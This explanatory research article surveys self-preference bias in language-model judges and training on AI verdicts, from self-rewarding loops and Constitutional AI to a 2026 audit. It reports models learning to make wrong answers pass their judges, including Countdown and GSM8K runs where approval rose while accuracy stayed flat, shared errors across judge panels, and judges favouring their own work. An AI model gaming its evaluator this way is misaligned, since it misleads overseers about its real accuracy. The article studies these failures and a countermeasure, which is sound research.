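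Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. The baseline doesn't correct for a writing style that judges in general like or dislike, so authorship may not explain all of these differences. Still, favouring one's own answers is probably not universal among language models, since nine of the judges did the reverse.

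### Own mistakes in rubric-based scoring

A rubric breaks a judgment into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains no commas. This leaves less room for taste, so it might prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models that judged their own and each other's work. Two of the three benchmarks were IFEval, which contains instructions about the form of an answer, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming problems with tests that the code must pass. A program could check every criterion in both.

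For each judge, the researchers divided the false-positive rate on its own answers by the rate on unrelated models' answers, counting false positives criterion by criterion. A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient towards its own work. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | False positives on own code | False positives on unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
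| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had by far the highest ratio. It rarely missed failures in unrelated models' code but missed more than a third of those in its own. Llama 4 Scout had a low ratio because it approved most failures, whoever wrote the code. It would be much worse than GPT-5 at filtering its own work, so a low ratio doesn't make a model a good judge of itself.

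The effect was weaker on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, 11 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were above it by a statistically significant margin. The third benchmark, HealthBench, uses medical conversations and more subjective criteria, and its reference was a majority vote of five models. There, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it rated all the models. Both Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than others'.

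GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot than other models' mistakes, because it passes most tests and its remaining errors may be subtle. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was for all 12 models to judge. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. They also compared models in pairs, using only tests that both had failed. In these comparisons, GPT-5 approved its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3 235B's.

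Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but the rest isn't necessarily favouritism. GPT-5 may have misread a problem when writing its code, then misread it the same way when judging. Claude's code could fail the same test because of a different mistake, which GPT-5 would notice. GPT-5's misreading would be a false belief in the sense of the previous section, and hiding the author's name wouldn't remove it. GPT-5 was also unusually lenient towards the related GPT-oss-120B, which is hard to explain by authorship alone.

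Some evidence suggests that judges favour answers they recognise as their own. The researchers asked the nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and smaller still on IFEval. But a judge may also be more likely to claim code as its own when the code looks correct to it, which would explain both the leniency and the recognition.

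Familiarity doesn't fully account for the effect either. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. It was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so little self-preference remained on those two. The judges' own outputs were too rare in the higher-perplexity groups for a useful comparison.

More reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from favouring their own answers. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63 because its remaining false approvals were more concentrated on its own work. Roytburg and colleagues had mixed results when their judges reasoned before choosing. Qwen2.5 14B's excess support for its own wrong answers rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points on MATH500, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 10.3 to −4.8 on a set of multiple-choice questions.

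### The effect of saying whose answer it is

The judges in these experiments mostly had to infer authorship, if they used it at all. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the prompt states who wrote each answer. To remove recognisable writing style, they had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, 30 times. The models all drew on the same sentences, so their answers differed only in which ones they chose. Those choices still revealed the author to some extent, since a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

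The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

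All ten judges tested by Chae and colleagues scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by that judge and one by another model. They then showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The effect was almost the same whether the label was true or false, and the real author made no measurable difference. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six judges both raised scores for work labelled as theirs and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

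The researchers repeated the test with research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiments don't show how often a label would make a judge accept a factual error. The results are consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's tendency to keep its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

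### What hiding authorship can fix

The easiest step is to remove any statement of who wrote the answer. In self-refinement, the draft usually appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. Chae and colleagues' results suggest that moving the draft to a fresh prompt without a label would remove one source of inflated scores. Labelling it as another model's work could make the scores too low, since that label lowered most judges' scores.

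An answer keeps its writing style when the author label is removed. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. On their measure, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70-billion-parameter version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting can therefore help, but it must leave the claims and reasoning intact so that the judge assesses the same answer. Pombal and colleagues' prompts didn't name the author, and GPT-5 still approved 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench.

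How much favouritism matters also depends on what the judge is comparing. A judge's preference for its own work distorts a ranking of different models. But if a model ranks only its own answers, an equal bonus for each leaves the order unchanged. The bonus also cancels out in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It still matters when an answer must reach a fixed score to pass. A preference for familiar text wouldn't cancel in the same way, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others, and the most typical one may be wrong.

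For the small and mid-sized models in Roytburg and colleagues' study, poor judgment explains about nine-tenths of the apparent self-preference on average. Favouritism may explain much of the rest, and it may account for a larger share of the apparent self-preference in some of the bigger models. Most of GPT-5's leniency when judging code applies only to its own work, but no experiment has yet shown how much of this is favouritism and how much comes from repeating the misunderstandings it had when it wrote the code.

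The earlier worked example shows roughly how much hiding authorship could help. Suppose the judge's probabilities are acceptance rates, so that it accepts 85% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 60% of all answers are correct. About 76% of the accepted answers will then be correct. If hiding authorship lowers the share of wrong answers accepted to 35% and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 78%. A judge that could recognise the mistakes and accepted only 10% of wrong answers would raise it to 93%.

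## How does training on AI verdicts work, and when has it helped?

Since 2022, several groups have trained models on AI verdicts and reported gains, sometimes as large as those from human feedback. Most of these methods depend on people more than their names suggest. The gains are clearest in helpfulness, style and harmlessness, where no answer key exists.

### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues set out the best-known version of the loop. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 good answers to requests. The other had 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A version of the model had written these judgments, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with the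 human rankings. After that, each round had six steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a pair, unless their scores are equal.
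5. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
6. The new model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues counted the initial training on human examples as the first of three iterations, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice, with 3,964 pairs and then 6,942. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.9% of comparisons after the first iteration, 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. The last score was higher than that of one version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard at the time.

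GPT-4 was the main judge of these gains. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and later versions again did better. Judgments from Anthropic's Claude 2 helped determine when to stop training in each round, so the loop had some outside supervision even after the human examples ran out.

The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the three iterations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length could explain part of the gain, since judges tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 later added a length-controlled win rate to correct for this.

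The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 60.3% after the first iteration to 57.7% after the third. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows better. They also noted that the Open Assistant requests included little reasoning, so the model got little practice at it.

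The model became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs after the first iteration to 81.7% after the third, although the later rounds contained no examples of judging. Earlier training on 1,630 examples selected by human rankings had produced a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

### Feedback from a judge that stays the same

About a year before the self-rewarding loop, Anthropic used AI feedback to make a model less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

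In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, for example by explaining how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. After four such revisions per request, they train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful, so a model can apparently remove harmful content without accurately describing what was wrong with it.

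In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to a harmful request, and a separate feedback model chose the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became training data for a preference model, which learned to score any answer. This training data combined 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The preference model then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

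Paid workers talked to the resulting models and compared their answers. They found the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the comparison wasn't quite fair to human feedback, because the workers who had supplied the earlier human labels tended to reward evasive refusals, whereas Bai and colleagues told the new workers to prefer answers that explained the objection. Part of the advantage may therefore come from having a clearer goal. Rewriting a principle is also much quicker than collecting new labels, but this benefit doesn't show that AI verdicts are more accurate.

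Training for too long also made some models overly harsh and led some to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful requests. The preference model evidently gave these phrases a high score, whether or not they suited the conversation.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a small PaLM 2 model on either human preference labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model. People, rather than a model, then judged the results.

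| Human ratings | Before either training | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the untrained starting point | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the same starting point | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows weren't statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people also liked the two kinds of summary equally. Both methods produced longer answers than the starting model, but still beat it after the researchers adjusted for length. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

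Lee and colleagues also tried weaker judges. A judge the same size as the model in training agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. People still preferred summaries from the model it trained to the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. In the helpful dialogue task, a model improved from its own verdicts. The researchers used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and took its scores directly as rewards, and people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time.

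A judge that is right on 63% of pairs can help if its mistakes have no common pattern, because they partly cancel out and the correct verdicts outweigh them over thousands of pairs. If the judge consistently favours length or a comforting phrase, its mistakes push the model in the same direction, and more data won't remove the effect. Lee and colleagues warned that training on AI labels could amplify a judge's biases for much the same reason, and recommended expert human labels for medicine, law and employment.

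The three methods also differ in what ties the verdicts to human judgment.

| Study | Who wrote the criteria | Does the judge change? | Human data behind the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers, as 16 principles | No | Labels for helpfulness, none for harmlessness |
| Lee and colleagues | Researchers, as rating instructions | No | Human labels helped select the prompt but didn't label the training pairs |
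| Yuan and colleagues | Researchers, as a five-point scale | Yes, every round | Example answers and rankings before the loop began |

### Attempts to repair the loop

The original loop trained the model to answer but not to judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University argued that gains would soon level off if the judge didn't improve. They gave Llama 3 8B a third role as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgments. The model wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer eleven times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgments in pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train the model towards the winning judgment. To limit the length of answers, they chose the shortest high-scoring answer as the good example and the longest low-scoring answer as the bad one.

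Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on judge training. Judge training also did little to improve the final judge. GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of its choices of the best and worst of seven answers by the original Llama model, compared with 64.4% for the loop without judge training. On pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, the difference was larger, 57.4% against 53.0%, but the original Llama model had already scored 56.0%.

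The meta-judge had meanwhile developed a strong bias toward higher scores. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% of the time in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge in the first two rounds but trained only the model's answering in the last two. A meta-judge with the same weights as the judge has no independent evidence about which score is right, so it can easily reward high scores instead of accurate ones.

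In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the implicit reward that DPO gives every answer as a second verdict from the same model. This reward should favour the same answers as the model's written verdict, but in Mistral 7B, a small open model, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, as expected by chance.

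Ordinary self-rewarding did not raise this model's length-controlled win rate, which was 10.7% both at the start and after three rounds. For a stronger version, already trained to follow instructions, the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Its uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers had also nearly doubled in length.

Zhou and colleagues then trained each model to make its two verdicts agree, and used only the pairs on which they did. They also penalised length in some rounds. The first model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while using a separate reward model trained on outside preference data raised it only to 15.9%. On a standard test of reward models, verdicts were more accurate when the two agreed, although two verdicts from the same weights can still agree on a false belief. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about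 36%.

The third repair addressed mathematics directly. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model judged one step of a solution at a time. It wrote six candidates for the next step and compared them in pairs. The best candidate continued the solution, and the best and worst became a training pair. The researchers had found that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed more with human ones when it compared steps (0.88) than when it scored whole solutions (0.32).

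They compared this method with ordinary self-rewarding on two Qwen mathematics models. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks, before and after three rounds of training on the models' own verdicts.

| Model | Judging whole answers | Judging steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.9% → 53.1% | 51.3% → 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | 57.1% → 55.8% | 55.9% → 60.6% |

Two small competition sets account for much of the improvement. The smaller model's 10-point gain on one of them is four more correct answers out of 40. Its gain on the larger MATH benchmark is better evidence that judging steps helped. It gained 3.8 points there, compared with 1.2 for whole-answer judging.

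The researchers also used outside help to train this judge before the loop began. They trained a separate model on human labels for individual steps, then used it and OpenAI's o1 to produce about 4,200 training examples of good judgments. These examples raised the smaller model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of the loop it was 92.2%. The loop taught the model to solve more problems, but its improvement as a judge came from the earlier training.

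### Four prompts for the same judge

Whether a loop works can depend on a few lines in the judge's prompt. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 works. Qwen2.5 7B was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a frozen copy of the model marked each answer correct or incorrect without seeing a reference solution. A program also checked the answers, but its verdicts didn't affect training.

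The researchers tried four prompts for the judge, from a simple one to one with explicit instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Under the first three, the model then began producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's rewards stayed high while the true rewards fell behind, and the model did poorly on the final test. This did not happen under the most explicit prompt, where the model improved by about 20%, much the same as when the program supplied the rewards.

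This shows that self-judging can match a formal checker on a task where checking is easy, but this would be hard to know without a formal checker. The researchers had revised the prompt to reduce false positives, which they could count only because a program could check the answers. A short trial wouldn't have been enough to tell, because all four prompts looked reliable at first.

They then moved on to integrals. On a simple set, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones, but the model still improved. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, although some of the apparent false positives were correct answers in a format that the program couldn't read. In a harder test, the model generated its own practice problems and reached 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. The researchers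 reported this as an 8% improvement on the base model. It was also one point above GPT-4o, but the exam had only 20 problems, so that difference means little. Progress then levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attributed to the limits of the frozen judge.

### What the theoretical guarantee leaves unproved

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. The reward in their proof is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer, rather than a written verdict, so the more likely the model is to write an answer, the higher that answer's reward.

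The proof makes several assumptions. The ideal result of each update must be a model that training can actually reach. The model must always give its most probable answer at least some minimum probability *c*, and that answer must always lead the runner-up by at least a margin γ in log-probability. The penalty for moving away from the previous model must also be small. Suppose that training lasts *T* rounds with *n* samples in each, and choose any δ between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of questions on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

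1 / (γδ√*n*) × [1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)].

Here κ₀ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly as *T* grows, so many rounds can make up for an unsure start. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, and it can be very large for long answers. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%, and the bound then guarantees little unless *n* is very large.

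The "top answer" in the formula is whichever one the model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60%, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 10%. If the penalty β is 1, the ideal update squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first wrong answer rises to 78% after one round and 94% after two, while the right answer falls to 20% and then 6%. With a smaller penalty, as in the theorem, the probabilities would change faster.

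Fu and colleagues call the early rounds "self-correction", but these rounds correct low confidence. The process raises accuracy when the model's most probable answer is usually right, much as rewarding the majority answer does. The theorem doesn't prove that this condition holds. It also doesn't cover the written scores that Yuan and colleagues use, since a model may give a high score to an answer it would rarely write.

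### AI feedback in current training

AI feedback is no longer just a cheap replacement for human preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI judges were later used for evaluation and, more recently, for rubric-based rewards on tasks without checkable answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used explicit criteria for success and tool use both to produce training data for its model Kimi K2 and to train the model on that data.

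Anthropic still uses a constitution, now a long document instead of 16 short principles. According to Fortune (2026), it is central to a training method in which the model criticises and revises its own responses. *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as crucial to training and as the final authority with which any other training should be consistent. Anthropic therefore still writes the standard, even when a model applies it. These descriptions do not include measurements of how accurate the model's verdicts are or how much they improve the model.

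*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the model grade its own answers against rubrics, which removes the need for a separate reward model. The paper reports better performance on hard tasks, but it tested the method only on the medical questions in HealthBench. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also has the model write its own rubric before it answers. The model could earn easy rewards by writing trivial criteria, but the method also rewards answers for meeting a reference rubric that the model didn't write.

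*AudioRSI* (2026) combines self-judging with ground truth. A model that answers questions about audio compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and the share of comparisons that each one wins becomes part of its reward:

total reward = reward for a correct answer + α × reward from self-comparison,

where α sets the weight of the model's own verdicts. The first term keeps correct answers in the objective. The second distinguishes between lines of reasoning that the first treats as equal, for example when all of them reach the right answer.

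### Conditions that the successes share

In the successful cases, people or a stronger source had helped define what counts as a good answer before training began. They wrote the criteria, supplied examples of good judgments, or chose the judge's prompt by comparing the resulting verdicts with trusted ones.

The judge also had to do better than chance. Zhou and colleagues' weaker Mistral model gave written verdicts that were right about 50% of the time on the standard test of reward models, and ordinary self-rewarding failed. Lee and colleagues' small judge agreed with people on 63% of pairs, and training on its labels worked. Zhang and colleagues' judges were right more than 90% of the time on individual steps, and their models improved at mathematics. The tests differ too much to give a threshold, but the results suggest that a judge modestly better than chance can be enough for style,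 while mathematics needs a more accurate judge or an easy way to check.

The models mostly learned to do more reliably what they could already do some of the time, such as writing a clear summary, declining a harmful request or solving a puzzle. None of these studies shows a model learning a new fact from its own verdicts.

The successful runs also either kept the judge fixed or lasted only two to four rounds of training on the model's own verdicts. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, training the judge produced a serious bias after a single round. A fixed judge avoids that kind of drift, but the model can still learn to fool it, as the Countdown experiment showed.

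## How does training on its own verdicts make a model's errors more convincing?

Besides being correct, an answer can win a judge's approval with a confident tone, tidy working or a number of about the right size. Training on the judge's verdicts strengthens whatever earns approval. The model may learn to give more correct answers if it can find them, but even if it can't, it may still learn to make its wrong answers look right.

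Telling these two outcomes apart requires a measure that doesn't depend on the judge. In the Countdown experiment, a program provided that measure. A July 2026 experiment also used an independent measure, this time for school mathematics, and tracked how far a model's approval of its own work diverged from whether the work was correct.

### An audit with hidden answers

The main model was Qwen3 4B, and the questions came from GSM8K. The model went through a short version of the self-rewarding loop, with two rounds of 128 questions each. It wrote four answers to each question, then scored each one's correctness itself from 0 to 1, based on the question, the final answer and a brief explanation. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Each training pair contained an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question, and DPO trained the model to prefer the accepted one.

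The judge was prompted to grade strictly, solve the problem itself and ignore any instructions inside the answer. To audit the loop, a program checked the model's answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the known correct answers. These correct answers were never shown to the writer or the judge and did not affect the reward.

The writer had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This kept its accuracy at about 20%, although the same model can solve about 93% of these problems when it reasons through them. The audit therefore had many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject.

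### How large the gap can get

The judge–truth gap is the judge's pass rate, or the share of answers it accepts, minus their accuracy, *a*. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up *a* × TPR of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − *a*) × FPR. Adding these gives the pass rate, and subtracting *a* gives

gap = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR,

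where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, or 1 − TPR. Wrong answers that pass widen the gap, and correct answers that fail narrow it.

Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct. The model passed 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones, so it passed 71.6% overall (0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716). That pass rate was 50.7 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

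The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can overrate a set of answers only by approving wrong ones. It reaches that limit when the judge accepts every answer, so that FPR is 1 and FNR is 0. If a model is right 95% of the time, such a judge overrates it by only 5 points. In this experiment, the limit was 79 points.

This limit helps explain why the gap varies between tasks, even without training. Lin and colleagues' 11 judges had gaps of 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, where the models being judged could reason and mostly answered correctly. The gaps were 23 to 36 points on open-ended writing, where human preferences took the place of correct answers.

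The limit also means that the false-positive rate is at least the gap divided by 1 − *a*, which is useful when only the pass rate and the accuracy are known.

### Approval rises and accuracy does not

Training raised the judge's pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew to about 74 points. Since about 80% of the answers were wrong, the judge must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong answers.

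The starting error rates suggest how this happened. About 72% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong, as were about 97% of those it rejected. If accepted and rejected answers had been paired at random, about 70% of the pairs would have contained two wrong answers. The true share probably differed, because the two answers in each real pair were to the same question. A pair of wrong answers gives the model no correct answer to learn from, and trains it towards the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

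Accuracy didn't improve, even though by the same estimate about 27% of the pairs would have ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Accuracy also stayed about the same in a control run where the true answers, rather than the judge, decided the reward. This suggests that with reasoning switched off, the model had little room to improve at mathematics under any reward. The pass rate didn't inflate in the control run, which shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

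Larger Qwen3 models had much the same problem. The next figures come from 128 somewhat easier test questions and are averages over three runs.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers accepted before | Pass rate after | Gap after, in points | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 18.0% → 15.9% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 30.5% → 29.9% | 65.2% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
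| 8 billion | 32.0% → 33.1% | 44.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14 billion | 42.2% → 39.1% | 60.8% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter model began as the strictest judge, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but after training it accepted at least 92%. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate once a model has trained on its verdicts.

### Other judges accept the same errors

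After a model trained on its own verdicts, judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of its wrong answers. This suggests that the model did more than exploit a quirk in its own weights, since a judge from another company should then still have rejected those answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers written before training and 57% of those written afterwards. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3 14B, which is related to the model that wrote the answers but much larger, accepted 77% of the wrong answers written after training.

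A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges did only slightly better than its strictest member, even when all three had to accept an answer. In one run, the panel passed 581 wrong answers (55%), and the average over three runs was 65%. If the judges in that run had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have passed about 497 (47%). So correlated errors explain part of the failure, but most of it came from how readily each judge accepted wrong answers.

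Training created much of this agreement. After training, the panel unanimously accepted 255 wrong answers that it would not have passed before. In 117 of these cases, none of the three judges had accepted the model's earlier answer.

Judges share some errors even without training on verdicts. Qwen3 1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, this time with reasoning switched on, and hidden tests showed which programs worked. Qwen3 1.7B accepted 45% of its own failing programs, Gemma 3 12B accepted 60% of them, and Qwen3 8B accepted 26%. All three models accepted 16% of the failing programs, about 2.4 times as many as if their errors had been independent.

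The panel did worse when its unanimous verdict became the training reward. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. The gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates shrank from 36 points to 6. Qwen3 14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 56% of the wrong answers at the start and 85% at the end. Answers that have to satisfy three judges at once probably rely less on the quirks of any one of them, which may be why a fourth judge also accepted them.

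A short argument shows why a stricter voting rule doesn't solve this. Let *s* be how convincing an answer looks, and let *q*₁(*s*), *q*₂(*s*) and *q*₃(*s*) be the probabilities that the three judges accept it. Suppose that none of these falls as *s* rises. Now take any rule that accepts an answer when all the judges approve, and that never switches from acceptance to rejection because one more judge approves. Majority voting is such a rule, and unanimity is the strictest one. If the judges decide independently once *s* is fixed, then

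probability that the panel accepts ≥ *q*₁(*s*) × *q*₂(*s*) × *q*₃(*s*).

If each of three judges accepts a very convincing wrong answer 95% of the time, a panel that requires a unanimous vote accepts it 86% of the time. If each judge accepts it 99% of the time, the panel accepts it 97% of the time. Training that makes answers more convincing raises all three judges' acceptance rates, and no voting rule of this kind can keep the panel's rate from rising too.

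The argument depends on every judge's approval rising with the same *s*. It doesn't apply to a judge that responds to something else, such as whether the answer matches one the judge worked out on its own.

### Making the judge answer first

When prompted to recompute the result and reject the answer if uncertain, Qwen3 4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Making the judge write down its own final answer before comparing reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, about one answer in this small sample. The judge could still see the answer it was judging, but could accept it only if the two matched. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

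The same rule helped Llama 3.1 8B. When the model scored answers directly, its true-positive rate was only 8 points above its false-positive rate. Answering the question first raised the difference to 91 points, and the model accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

A stricter version of the check hides the answer being judged until the judge has solved the problem itself. With this check, Qwen3 4B accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones on the full test set, both before and after training on ordinary verdicts. When the check was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions. The check prevented this inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

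A simple bound explains the low false-positive rates. Call the judge's own answer *S* and the answer under judgment *A*. The judge accepts only when *S* = *A*. If *A* is wrong, then *S* must be wrong too. So, as long as seeing *A* has no influence on *S*,

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy at solving the problems.

Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the problems, so the bound is about 7%. Strictly, the bound depends on the judge's accuracy on the questions the writer got wrong. The writer got about 80% of the questions wrong, so even if all the judge's failures fell on those, the bound would rise only to about 9%. The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers are seldom the same number. They would match more often on multiple-choice questions with few options.

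The bound can also show that a judge isn't reasoning independently. A judge that can solve 93% of the problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be comparing them with its own answers, so the answer it is judging must be influencing its verdict.

The bound guarantees less for ordinary self-evaluation. If the writer and the judge have learned the same false claim, *S* and *A* will often match. The judge in this experiment had an advantage because it could work the problem out and the writer couldn't. In runs with a Gemma model as the writer, for example, the solver had its reasoning mode on and up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the order of the steps.

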